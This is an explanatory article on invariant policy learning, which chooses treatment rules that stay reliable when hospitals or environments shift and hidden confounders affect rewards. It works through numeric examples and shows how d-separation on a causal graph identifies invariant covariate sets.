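# Invariant policies: choosing actions when environments change and hidden variables affect the reward

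## Learning a decision rule from past data when conditions change

An invariant policy is a rule for choosing actions that relies only on observed variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting where people may use the rule. The subject lies between causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, and reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. For example, an algorithm can learn a dosing rule from hospital records of the dose each patient received and how the patient fared. The same rule may do harm at another hospital, even though the drug acts on the body in the same way there. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) defined invariant policies and identified when they protect best against such a change of setting.

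### A doctor choosing a dose

The starting point is the contextual bandit, a standard model of one-step decisions. For example, a doctor prescribes warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose varies considerably between patients. The doctor first sees facts about the patient, such as age, weight and other medicines, which are called covariates and written X1, X2 and so on, or X together. The doctor then picks an action A from a finite list, such as a low, medium or high dose. The reward R is a number that measures how well the treatment went. Each patient is a new draw, unaffected by what happened to the previous one, whereas in full reinforcement learning an action also changes the situation in which the next decision is made.

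Some variables that affect the reward are not recorded. In the warfarin example, one could be a genetic variant that nobody tested for. U denotes these hidden variables.

A policy π gives, for each possible x, the probability π(a | x) of each action a. For example, a doctor who gives every patient over seventy the low dose follows a policy that assigns that dose probability 1 for those patients. If a trial chooses between two doses by tossing a coin, each dose has probability 1/2. The value of a policy is its expected reward, which is the average reward over many repetitions of the same process. In each repetition, we draw a patient (X, U), then an action from the policy given X alone, then a reward given X, U and the action.

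"Offline" means that the algorithm cannot try out doses itself and has to learn from a table of past cases. Each case lists the covariates, the action, the reward and the probabilities with which the logging policy, the policy that chose the recorded actions, picked among the doses. The table holds only the reward of the dose that the patient received, so the data can support a comparison only if the logging policy gave every dose some chance for every kind of patient. For simplicity, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the logging probabilities are known, but their results also cover the case in which one has to estimate them from the data.

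The classical aim is to find the policy with the highest value, assuming that future patients come from the same distribution as past ones.

### Several environments and the worst of them

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a time period, with its own distribution of covariates and hidden variables. The training data come from a few environments, and each recorded case is labeled with its environment. The policy must work in a larger class of environments, most of which nobody has observed.

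The obvious procedure is pooled learning: merge the data of all training environments, drop the labels, and choose the policy with the highest average reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues use it as their baseline and judge policies by a stricter standard, the robust value:

V(π) = infₑ Eₑ[R], with actions drawn from π.

Here Eₑ is the expectation in environment e, and the infimum is over the whole class, including unseen environments. With finitely many environments, it is the lowest expected reward among them. The standard suits medicine and other fields where one very bad deployment outweighs several good ones. It does not depend on how likely each environment is, and the same researchers acknowledge that someone who knows more about the place of deployment may prefer another objective.

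No amount of training data can guarantee a good robust value if anything about the environment can change, so we have to specify what can change and what must stay the same.

### A causal model of what may change

The theory uses a structural causal model, which gives every variable an assignment, a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and stand for everything the model leaves out. The sign ":=" marks the direction of influence. For example, changing the dose changes the outcome, but changing an entry in the outcome column would not change the dose. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe any learning system's environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms of this kind, and argue that every standard reinforcement learning problem implicitly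 contains such a model. The bandit with several environments has four assignments.

| Variables | Assignment | What can alter the function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden variables | U := sₑ(X, U, noise) | the environment |
| Covariates | X := hₑ(X, U, noise) | the environment |
| Action | A := g(X, noise) | the policy |
| Reward | R := f(X, U, A, noise) | nothing |

(X and U also appear on the right-hand sides because one covariate may depend on another, and one hidden variable on another. No variable may cause itself, directly or in a circle.)

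The last row contains the basic restriction that an environment can change the reward through its patients' recorded and unrecorded traits, but not by changing the function f that turns a given patient and dose into an outcome. This is plausible for a drug whose chemistry is the same everywhere. It fails if one hospital scores outcomes on a different scale or a supplier ships a different formulation under the same name.

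The assignments define a graph in which each variable is a node. Each variable has an arrow into it from every variable on the right-hand side of its assignment, and every covariate has an arrow into the action. An extra node for the environment has an arrow into each variable whose assignment differs between environments. Under the basic restriction, the environment node therefore has no arrow into the reward or the action. A rule called d-separation gives the independences between variables that the graph implies.

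Using the theory does not require knowing the functions or the full graph. Transportability researchers also study how to carry findings from one population to another, but they start from a known graph and known differences between the populations. Saengkyongam and colleagues still assume that every combination of covariate values can occur in every environment. A new hospital may therefore have many more old patients than the training hospitals had, but every kind of patient it has must also have been possible in the training hospitals.

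### Two kinds of shift

When the environment changes, the distribution of the covariates can change, as when the new hospital has older patients. The expected reward for given covariates and a given action can also change, as when patients with the same record who receive the same dose now fare differently. In research on prediction, the assumption that only the first change happens is called covariate shift, and the second kind of change is often called concept shift.

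A change of the first kind alone does little harm to a learned policy. If the expected reward given x and a is the same in every environment, so is the best action for each x, and a policy that picks that action is optimal whatever the mix of patients. Saengkyongam and colleagues use this to prove that pooled learning attains the best robust value when the observed covariates account for all the environment's influence on the reward, as they do when there are no hidden variables. The proof assumes that the policy can choose an action separately for each x.

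It may seem that the second kind of shift cannot occur at all, since f is fixed. It can, because the records do not show U. What the records show is an average over the hidden variable:

Eₑ[R | x, a] = Σᵤ E[R | x, u, a] · Pₑ(u | x).

The first factor under the sum comes from f and is the same in all environments. The second is the share of patients with hidden value u among those with covariates x, which can differ between environments.

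An invented example makes the size of the effect visible. One patient in five carries a genetic variant that nobody records, and the expected rewards are these in every hospital:

| | Low dose | High dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Non-carrier | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The only covariate is a warning note in the file, which one patient in five has at each hospital. At hospital A, nurses add the note after a bleeding episode, and 80% of patients with a note are carriers, compared with 5% of those without. At hospital B, they add it when a patient misses blood tests, which carriers seldom do, so only 10% of patients with a note are carriers, compared with 22.5% of those without. For a patient with a note at hospital A, the low dose has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and the high dose 0.32. At hospital B, the low dose has an expected reward of 0.54 and the high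 dose 0.74. The low dose is therefore better for these patients at hospital A and the high dose at hospital B, although the drug works identically in both. Comparing only the covariates would show no difference between the hospitals, because notes are equally common in both.

Merging equal amounts of data from both gives an average of 0.68 for the low dose and 0.53 for the high dose among patients with a note. Pooled learning therefore prescribes the low dose to these patients and the high dose to the rest. An alternative is a rule that ignores the note.

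| Policy | Hospital A | Hospital B | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low dose if there is a note, otherwise high | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| High dose for everyone | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Pooled learning gives a higher average reward than the second policy but a lower worst-case reward, even though its training data include both hospitals. More patients from the same two hospitals would not change its choice. The second policy is an invariant policy of the simplest kind, since it uses no covariates, and its expected reward is the same at both hospitals because the share of carriers is the same. It earns 0.10 less than the pooled policy at hospital A, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to hospital B and places like it. If the files contained a genetic test, this trade-off would disappear, because pooled learning would give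 carriers the low dose and others the high dose, for an expected reward of 0.82 at either hospital.

In this example the environment acts on the covariate, but it can also act on the hidden variable. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that learns from the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, and is then used for recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. The relation between obesity and disease differs there because the data don't record smoking. If smoking is the only unrecorded variable that changed, the distribution of disease given smoking and the recorded features stays the same. *When Shift Happens* (2025) traces the common types of shift to such changes in an unobserved variable. If the variable affects the outcome only through the covariates, the result is covariate shift alone. If it also affects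 the outcome directly, covariate shift and concept shift can occur together. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction and notes that there has been comparatively little research on adapting models to concept shift from unobserved confounders.

### Two kinds of hidden confounding

A hidden variable confounds two others when it influences both and so creates an association between them that doesn't come from one causing the other. In the example, the variant confounds the warning note and the reward. Most work on hidden confounding in decision problems is instead about confounding between the action and the reward.

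da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate that other problem with doctors who sense that a patient is in a grave condition, though nothing in the record shows it, and treat more aggressively for that reason. Such patients do badly under any treatment, so the records make aggressive treatment look harmful even if it helps. In symbols, the recorded average for action a weights the hidden values by P(u | x, a), whereas the effect of giving a to everyone with covariates x calls for the weights P(u | x).

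Past data can be misleading even within a single hospital, before any change of environment. If there is no warning note, and doctors recognise carriers by some sign they never write down, they might give the low dose to 90% of carriers and 10% of other patients. With the rewards in the table above, the average recorded reward would then be 0.78 for each dose, but giving everyone the low dose would yield only 0.58, and giving everyone the high dose 0.68.

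In the theory of invariant policies this cannot happen, because the logging policy uses only the observed covariates. Given x, the choice of dose is therefore independent of U, so the two sets of weights coincide, and the records of each environment correctly show what each dose achieves there for patients with covariates x. The problem arises only when the policy is used in another environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore call their problem complementary to that of confounded actions, for which other methods exist.

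The assumption is safe when software or a written protocol determined the actions from recorded fields. It is a strong assumption for ordinary clinical records, because experienced doctors also base their decisions on what they observe in the patient, not only on the file.

### From finding causes to choosing actions

The idea that a causal mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change is old. Econometricians called it autonomy, and they usually cite Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a statistical procedure for finding causes. The distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes on any other variable in the system. The procedure therefore goes through the possible sets of predictors, keeps each set for which the distribution of the target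 given those predictors appears to be the same in all environments, and reports the predictors that all the remaining sets share. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more under interventions than without them. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the procedure kept the second gene alone as a candidate set. The paper deals mainly with the case in which no hidden variable influences the target.

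In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) used invariance to make predictions in new environments. The usual covariate shift assumption requires a stable relation between the target and all predictors together, but they required only that the relation be stable for some subset of the predictors. They proved that predicting from that subset gives the smallest worst-case error over all new environments that preserve the relation. They also compared this method with pooling in a linear model where one extra predictor is an effect of the target and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, pooling has the larger expected error even on average. If the strength has a nonzero average, pooling has the larger expected error once the variation is large enough.

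The guarantee assumes that a relation which held in all the observed environments will also hold in the next one, and training data cannot confirm this. Policies depend on the same assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and doubt that anyone can prove anything of substance about unseen environments without an assumption of this type.

In 2021, Saengkyongam and colleagues extended the use of invariance from predictions to policies. A few earlier papers had already used invariance in reinforcement learning, but they considered its role and benefit there unclear. Unlike in prediction, the person who applies the rule influences the outcome. If a policy chooses the dose using a covariate that shifts between environments, such as the warning note, the shift affects the reward through the dose. Whether the reward behaves the same way across environments, given a set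 of covariates, therefore depends on both the covariates and the policy.

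## A linear example worked out in numbers

In the warning-note example, the same entry in a patient's file meant that the low dose was better at one hospital and the high dose at the other. Saengkyongam and colleagues illustrate this failure with a small linear model in which a single number controls how a covariate relates to the hidden variable. With this model, we can compute a policy's expected reward in every possible environment. The researchers leave most coefficients unspecified, so we chose the values below for easy arithmetic and did the calculations ourselves.

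### The model

There is one hidden variable, two covariates and two actions:

U := noise

X1 := gU + noise

X2 := noise

R := X2/2 + U + noise, for action 0

R := −(X2/2 + U) + noise, for action 1

Each noise term is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each environment has its own value of g, and nothing else differs between environments.

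In medical terms, the actions could be two treatments and U a genetic trait that nobody recorded. Patients with a high U do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1. X2 is a recorded measurement that affects how well each treatment works. X1 is a laboratory value that has no effect on the outcome and is informative only because the trait influences it. The trait raises X1 where g is positive and lowers it where g is negative. The sign of g could differ between hospitals if, for instance, doctors at one routinely give people with the trait a supplement that lowers the value. In the causal graph, U and the environment both have arrows into X1, but neither has an arrow into X2 in this version of the model.

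Let M be X2/2 + U. The expected reward given U and X2 is M for action 0 and −M for action 1, so the right action is 0 when M is positive and 1 when M is negative. Because M is zero on average, giving everyone the same treatment has an expected reward of 0, and so does tossing a coin. A doctor who could observe U would always choose correctly, for an expected reward of 0.892, while always choosing wrongly would give −0.892.

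### From the covariates to a rule

A policy cannot use U, so the most it can do is estimate U from X1. Suppose the estimate is bX1 for some number b. The best b is the one for which the error U − bX1 is uncorrelated with X1. Since U has variance 1, the covariance of U and X1 is g, and the variance of X1 is g² + 1. The condition is therefore g − b(g² + 1) = 0, which gives

E[U | X1] = gX1/(g² + 1).

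For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so no curved formula could do better than this straight line. X2 contains no information about U.

The expected reward of action 0 given both covariates is then X2/2 + gX1/(g² + 1), and that of action 1 is the negative of this. At g = 1, the expected reward of action 0 is (X1 + X2)/2, so the best policy in that environment is to choose action 0 if X1 + X2 is positive and action 1 otherwise. A learner with plenty of data from that environment will arrive at this policy, which we call the sum rule.

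At g = −1, the expected reward of action 0 is (X2 − X1)/2. Saengkyongam and colleagues use training at g = 1 and deployment at g = −1 to explain in words why the learned policy becomes harmful. For example, the sum rule assigns action 0 to a patient with X1 = 1.5 and X2 = −0.5. The expected reward of that action for this patient is 0.5 at g = 1 and −1 at g = −1.

The invariant rule uses only X2. It chooses action 0 if X2 is positive and action 1 otherwise, so the same patient gets action 1. That action has an expected reward of 0.25 in every environment, averaged over all patients with X2 = −0.5, whatever their X1.

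### The expected reward in every environment

Both rules choose action 0 when a score T is positive, where T is X1 + X2 for the sum rule and X2 for the invariant rule. So one calculation gives the value of both rules.

1. The expected reward is the average of M over patients, with the sign reversed for those whose T is negative.
2. Because M and T are normal with mean zero, the average of M among patients with a given T is cT/v, where c is the covariance of M and T and v is the variance of T.
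3. Reversing the sign when T is negative turns T into its absolute value |T|, so the expected reward is c/v times the average of |T|.
4. The average of |T| for a normal variable with mean zero and variance v is √(2/π)·√v, or about 0.798√v.

The value of such a rule is therefore √(2/π)·c/√v. For the sum rule, c = g + 1/2 and v = g² + 2, so

V(sum rule) = √(2/π) · (g + 1/2)/√(g² + 2).

The invariant rule has c = 1/2 and v = 1, which gives 0.399 for every g. The last column of the table shows what the best policy could achieve if someone knew g in advance.

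| g | Sum rule | Invariant rule | Best policy for that g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.399 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.399 | 0.691 |
| 0.215 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.433 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.399 | 0.535 |
| −1 | −0.230 | 0.399 | 0.691 |
| −2 | −0.489 | 0.399 | 0.818 |
| −10 | −0.751 | 0.399 | 0.889 |
| falling without limit | approaches −0.798 | 0.399 | approaches 0.892 |

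At g = 0, the laboratory value X1 is pure noise, and the sum rule has a lower value than the invariant rule because a large X1 can outweigh the information in X2. At g = −1, the sum rule is worse than tossing a coin.

X1 is as informative at g = −1 as at g = 1, since the best policy reaches 0.691 in both cases. At g = −1, that policy picks action 0 when X2 is larger than X1. The sum rule fails there because it gives X1 the wrong sign, and choosing the right sign requires knowing the sign of g.

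The two rules disagree on about 30% of patients at both g = 1 and g = −1. For those patients, switching from the invariant rule to the sum rule gains an average of 0.96 per patient at g = 1 and loses 2.07 at g = −1. The loss is larger because the sum rule goes against X2 whenever the rules disagree. At g = 1, the effect of X1 outweighs that of X2, so the sum rule still does better, but at g = −1 both covariates favour the invariant rule's action.

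### When the covariate is worth using

The sum rule and the invariant rule have equal value when (g + 1/2)/√(g² + 2) = 1/2. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives 3g² + 4g − 1 = 0, and the only root that also solves the original equation is g = (√7 − 2)/3, or about 0.215. The sum rule is better when g is above this value, and the invariant rule is better when g is below it.

The rule with the better robust value therefore depends on the class of environments. If g can only lie between 0.5 and 2, the sum rule's worst value is 0.532, and giving up X1 would lower the reward in every environment without improving the worst case. Saengkyongam and colleagues make the general point that using a confounded covariate can be beneficial in every environment if environments do not change the system too strongly.

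If the class includes g = 0, however, no policy can have a robust value above 0.399, which is the value of the invariant rule. In that environment, the expected reward of action 0 given both covariates is X2/2, so no policy can do better than to follow the sign of X2. The general guarantee for invariant policies also relies on environments in which the confounded covariates carry no information about the hidden variable.

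The sum rule can be the better choice if the goal is a high average reward rather than a good worst case. Suppose that each future hospital has either g = 1 or g = −1. The sum rule then has a higher average reward than the invariant rule if fewer than about 32% of the hospitals have g = −1. A health service that expects one such hospital in ten might therefore accept the sum rule, even though patients at that hospital would do worse on average than with a coin toss.

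The invariant rule's value stays at 0.399 because X2 has the same distribution in every environment in this version of the model. In the original model, the environment can also shift the mean of X2. If the mean rises from 0 to 1, the rule's value rises to 0.583, because more patients have an X2 far from zero, and the choice between treatments matters more for them. The best action for each X2 stays the same. An invariant policy can therefore have different expected rewards in different environments, even though the relation between its covariates and the reward is fixed.

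### Watching the covariates does not reveal the change

A hospital that runs the sum rule can miss trouble even if it checks whether its patients still resemble the training population. In this model, X1 is normal with mean 0 and variance g² + 1, and it is independent of X2. Since only the square of g appears, the two covariates have the same joint distribution at g = 1 and g = −1. Even unlimited covariate records could be used to determine only the size of g, not its sign. The share of patients who receive each treatment is also the same at both values.

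The same check can also signal a problem when the rule is performing better. If g rises from 1 to 2, the variance of X1 rises from 2 to 5, which any comparison of the two populations would detect. But the value of the sum rule also rises, from 0.691 to 0.814.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the extreme form of the problem, in which the pictures in a classification task stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. The linear example is milder because X1 changes its meaning in this way but X2 keeps its meaning.

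Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked the point on 1.37 million consumer loans issued over eleven years. He altered the data in three ways: changing the borrowers' features, changing both the features and the repayment outcomes, and changing only how outcomes depend on features. Four monitors tracked the features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. When only the link between features and outcomes changed, none of the four monitors moved in any time window. This was inevitable because the monitors never use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a verification of a structural limit. He also cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation.

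Observed rewards can reveal a change in g that the covariates cannot. When g goes from 1 to −1, the average reward under the sum rule falls by 0.92. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of roughly 1.4, so the average of 25 of them has a standard error of about 0.3, and a few dozen outcomes would usually be enough to detect a fall of this size. In practice, the difficulty is waiting for those outcomes. According to Solozobov, they take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, and the rule stays in use in the meantime.

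Rewards alone are not always enough to detect the change. If a coin toss chooses the treatment, the rewards have the same distribution at every g, because neither M nor the noise depends on g. The change then appears only in how rewards vary with X1 for a given treatment. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats a changed link between inputs and outcomes as identifiable only with outcome data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing the covariates and the true outcomes jointly.

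### Pooling two environments

To see whether data from a second environment would correct the learner's mistake, suppose the training data contain equal numbers of patients from a hospital with g = 1 and a hospital with g = 2. A coin toss decided each patient's treatment. Here pooled learning fits a linear formula for the expected reward of each treatment and picks the treatment with the higher predicted reward.

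All the variables have mean zero at both hospitals, so the pooled covariance of U and X1 is the average of 1 and 2, which is 3/2. The pooled variance of X1 is the average of 2 and 5, or 7/2. The fitted weight on X1 is the ratio of the two, 3/7, which lies between the correct weights for the two hospitals, 1/2 and 2/5. X2 gets its correct weight of 1/2. The learned rule is therefore "action 0 if 3X1/7 + X2/2 is positive". Multiplying through by 14 turns the score into 6X1 + 7X2, and the earlier formula gives

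V(pooled rule) = √(2/π) · (6g + 7/2)/√(36g² + 85).

At the two training hospitals, this rule has a value of 0.689 (g = 1) and 0.817 (g = 2), both within 0.002 of the best possible. Testing it on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not reveal how poorly it does at g = −1, where its value is −0.181, only slightly better than the −0.230 of the rule learned from one hospital.

If a hospital with g = −1 replaces the one with g = 2, the correct weights on X1 are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel when the two hospitals are pooled in equal amounts. Pooled learning then gives X1 no weight and happens to find the invariant rule. A more flexible model would find the same rule, because X1 has the same distribution at both hospitals and the two lines cancel at every value of X1.

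The success depends on the proportions, as the following table shows for different mixtures of the same two hospitals.

| Share of training data from g = −1 | Weight on X1 | Value at g = 1 | Value at g = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.691 | −0.230 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.687 | −0.159 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

Although a quarter of the training data comes from the second hospital, the learned rule does no better there than a coin toss. In the pooled average, a small loss at the hospital with many patients would outweigh a large gain at the one with few.

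Equal proportions are not enough either. For any set of environments with equal amounts of data, the linear fit gives X1 the weight

(average of g)/(1 + average of g²),

which is zero only if the values of g average zero. With one hospital at g = 1 and another at g = −2, the weight is −1/7. The learned rule then reads X1 in the reverse direction, and its value at g = 1 is only 0.159.

### Why more pooled data does not cure the failure

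A larger sample reduces random error in the fitted weights. In the pool of g = 1 and g = 2, the weight on X1 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 100 patients and 0.006 with 10,000. At both sample sizes, the estimates centre on 3/7. The rule would have a positive value at g = −1 only if the weight were below 1/4, which the larger sample makes less likely. The extra patients give a more precise estimate of a relation that holds in the training mixture but reverses in the new environment.

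More hospitals help only if they change the average of g in the right way. Ten more hospitals with positive g would leave the weight on X1 positive. Even a small weight is a problem if g can take any value. With a positive weight b on X1, the rule's value falls below zero once g is less than −1/(4b), and it approaches −0.798 as g falls further. For b = 0.01, the threshold is g = −25, which may be too extreme to worry about in practice. But if g has no limits, every linear rule of this kind with a nonzero weight on X1 has the same robust value, −0.798.

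There is evidence from real patients that adding training data can hurt. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained neural networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, first on one hospital dataset and then on that dataset plus another. They used four datasets and nine disease labels. They divided the test images into four groups, by dataset and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded each network's accuracy in its worst group. Adding the second dataset lowered this accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons, even though the test images came from the same two sources as the enlarged training set. When the researchers held the total number of images fixed, the figure rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

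The mechanism there differs from the one in the linear example. A disease can be several times as common in one dataset as in another, and the networks could recognise the source of an image from features unrelated to the disease. Merging the datasets therefore created a shortcut, a correlation between source and disease that does not exist within either dataset. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy improved for the patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and declined for the others. Making the disease equally common in the two datasets often helped, but not always. The study concerns prediction rather than the choice of treatments and does not test invariant policies, but it shows that merging sources can do harm in real data as well as in an example with invented coefficients.

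In the linear example, pooled learning discards the hospital labels, which contain the information it lacks. Fitting each hospital separately would give X1 a weight of 1/2 where g = 1 and 2/5 where g = 2, while X2 would get 1/2 at both. The difference in X1's weights is a sign that its role is unstable, and statistical tests for invariance check for differences of this kind.

But labels help only if the training environments differ in a way the comparison can detect. Hospitals with g = 1/2 and g = 2 both give X1 a weight of 2/5, because at the second hospital X1 follows the trait more closely but also varies over a wider range. A comparison of average rewards for given covariates would find no difference between these hospitals, so X1 would wrongly appear safe to use. Only the scatter around the averages differs, with the variance of U given X1 equal to 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.2 at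 the second.

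## Reading invariant covariates off a causal graph

Fitted weights can hide a covariate's instability, as the hospitals with g = 1/2 and g = 2 showed. A causal graph avoids this problem because it requires no data. If we know which variables influence which, and which of them the environment changes, we can use d-separation to work out which sets of covariates are certain to keep the same relation to the reward. D-separation is a rule for deciding whether a graph implies that two variables are independent once we know the values of certain others.

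### Paths, colliders and d-separation

A path between two nodes is a route through the graph that visits no node twice and may follow arrows forwards or backwards. At each node between its ends, a path has one of three shapes.

| Shape | Example | The two ends, if we know nothing about the middle | The two ends, once we know the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | rain → wet road → skidding | dependent | independent |
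| Fork | grey hair ← age → reading glasses | dependent | independent |
| Collider | first coin → at least one tail ← second coin | independent | dependent |

In a chain or fork, conditioning on the middle variable makes the two outer variables independent. For example, people with grey hair are more likely to own reading glasses, but not among people of the same age. Conditioning on a collider can instead make independent variables dependent. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the example of two independent coins, which become dependent once we learn that at least one of them shows tails. If the first coin then shows heads, the second must show tails.

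In the linear example, X1 is a collider because the environment and U both have arrows into it. Knowing which hospital a patient attends doesn't help us predict the trait U. But if we also know that the patient's X1 is 1.5, the expected value of U is 0.75 at a hospital with g = 1 and −0.75 at a hospital with g = −1.

To condition on a variable means to compare only cases in which it has the same value. A descendant of a node is any node that we can reach from it by following arrows forwards. A set S of nodes blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

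1. The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in S.
2. The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

A path that S does not block is open. S d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. The second condition includes descendants because they carry information about the collider. For example, reading a note that reads "not both heads" has the same effect as seeing the coins' combined result, and reading an unreliable note has a similar but weaker effect.

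### From the graph to probabilities

The Markov property links d-separation, which is a property of the graph, to conditional independence. If S d-separates two variables in the graph of a structural causal model, the variables are independent given S, whatever the model's functions and noise distributions. Xiang (2026) states only this direction in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*. The converse can fail because two influences may cancel, leaving two variables independent despite an open path. Researchers therefore need an additional assumption, called faithfulness, to infer d-separation from data.

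The environment is not a random variable, so saying that the reward is independent of the hospital has no immediate meaning. Saengkyongam and colleagues solve this by treating the environment as if it were random. Suppose a coin toss sends each patient to one of two hospitals. The ordinary Markov property then applies to the coin. If S d-separates the environment from the reward, the reward is independent of the coin given the covariates in S, so its distribution given those covariates is the same at both hospitals. The same argument works for any two environments, even if the class has infinitely many.

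### The definition of an invariant set

Let S be a set of covariates that a policy might use. To check it, we take the causal graph and delete every arrow into the action that starts at a covariate outside S. The remaining graph is written Gˢ. S is an invariant set if it d-separates the environment from the reward in Gˢ:

R ⊥ environment | S, in the graph Gˢ.

Any policy that uses only the covariates in S is then invariant, because the Markov property implies that the distribution of the reward given those covariates is the same in every environment under that policy.

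The deleted arrows represent information that the policy does not use. Keeping them in the graph would make some invariant sets appear non-invariant. For example, {X2} is an invariant set in the linear example, but the sum rule, which chooses action 0 when X1 + X2 is positive, also uses X1. This creates the path environment → X1 → action → reward, which X2 does not block. Among patients with X2 = 0, the sum rule has an average reward of 0.564 at g = 1 and −0.564 at g = −1. The reward given X2 therefore changes between environments under this policy, but not under any policy that uses only X2.

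The problem remains when we compare only patients who received the same action. Under the sum rule, patients with X2 = 0 received action 0 exactly when X1 was positive. Their average reward is again 0.564 at g = 1 and −0.564 at g = −1. In the graph, the action is a descendant of X1 under this policy, so conditioning on the action opens the path environment → X1 ← U → reward. This matters for recorded data whenever the logging policy used covariates outside S.

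### The four possible sets in the linear example

Two covariates have four subsets to check. In the original model, the environment changes the link between U and X1 and the mean of X2, so it has an arrow into each covariate. Two paths lead from the environment to the reward without passing through the action.

| Set S | environment → X1 ← U → reward | environment → X2 → reward | Invariant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
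| no covariates | blocked | open | no |
| {X1} | open | open | no |
| {X2} | blocked | blocked | yes |
| {X1, X2} | open | blocked | no |

The first path is blocked as long as X1 is outside S, because X1 is a collider on it and has no descendants in S. Putting X1 into S opens the path. The second path is a chain, so X2 has to be in S to block it.

Paths through the action don't affect whether S is invariant. In Gˢ, every arrow into the action starts at a covariate in S. Any path that uses such an arrow has that covariate as the middle of a chain or fork, so S blocks the path.

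These examples match the table. With no covariates, a policy that gives everyone action 0 has an expected reward of half the mean of X2, so its expected reward rises from 0 to 0.5 if the mean rises from 0 to 1. With X1 alone, and a mean of 0 for X2, action 0 has an expected reward of 0.75 at g = 1 and −0.75 at g = −1 for patients with X1 = 1.5. Adding X2 removes the dependence on the mean of X2 but not the dependence on g. X2 alone is the only set for which the covariate's value determines the expected reward of each action.

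If the environment does not shift X2, as in most of the earlier calculations, the second path disappears. The set with no covariates is then invariant too, although giving everyone the same treatment yields a lower reward than choosing treatment by the sign of X2. Invariance therefore guarantees that a relation is stable but does not measure how useful it is.

### A covariate that is safe without being a cause

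An invariant set can include covariates that do not cause the reward, so X1 does not fail merely because it is not a cause. Saengkyongam and colleagues show this with a graph that has a third covariate, X3, which does not cause the reward either. The hidden variable has an arrow into both X1 and X3, but the environment has no arrow into X3. The sets {X2} and {X2, X3} are both invariant, but no set that contains X1 is.

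We can add such a covariate to the linear example by setting

X3 := U + noise,

with standard normal noise as before. X3 could be a second laboratory value that the genetic trait raises in the same way at every hospital. It has no effect on the outcome, so a drug that lowered X3 would not help anyone. It is useful only because it reveals something about the trait.

For the set {X2, X3}, the path environment → X1 ← U → reward is still blocked, because X1 is outside the set and X3 is not a descendant of X1. X2 blocks the path environment → X2 → reward. Every other path from the environment to the reward goes through the action, and X2 or X3 blocks each of them. The path X3 ← U → reward is open, so X3 is informative about the reward, but this path does not make X3 unstable because it does not start at the environment.

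Adding X3 greatly increases the policy's value. Given X3, the expected value of U is X3/2, so the expected reward of action 0 is (X2 + X3)/2, and the best policy on these two covariates chooses action 0 when X2 + X3 is positive. The covariance c of X2 + X3 with X2/2 + U is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and the variance v of X2 + X3 is 1 + 2 = 3, so the earlier formula √(2/π)·c/√v gives a value of 0.691. This value is the same in every environment because the calculation does not involve g.

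The next table compares this policy with one that uses X2 alone and one that uses all three covariates. The three-covariate policy is the best one for g = 1, where the expected value of U given X1 and X3 is (X1 + X3)/3. It chooses action 0 when X2/2 + (X1 + X3)/3 is positive.

| Covariates used | g = 1 | g = −1 | g = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X2 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
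| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.764 | 0.290 | −0.087 |

Adding X1 to the other two covariates raises the value by 0.073 at g = 1 and lowers it by 0.401 at g = −1. Including X3 limits the damage, since the sum rule without X3 had a value of −0.230 at g = −1, but X1 is still unsafe to use.

The reliability of X3 depends on there being no arrow from the environment to X3. The graph has to describe the whole class of environments, including those nobody has observed. If even one future hospital treats patients in a way that changes how the trait affects X3, the arrow belongs in the graph, and X3 becomes as unreliable as X1.

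### Covariates that no invariant set can contain

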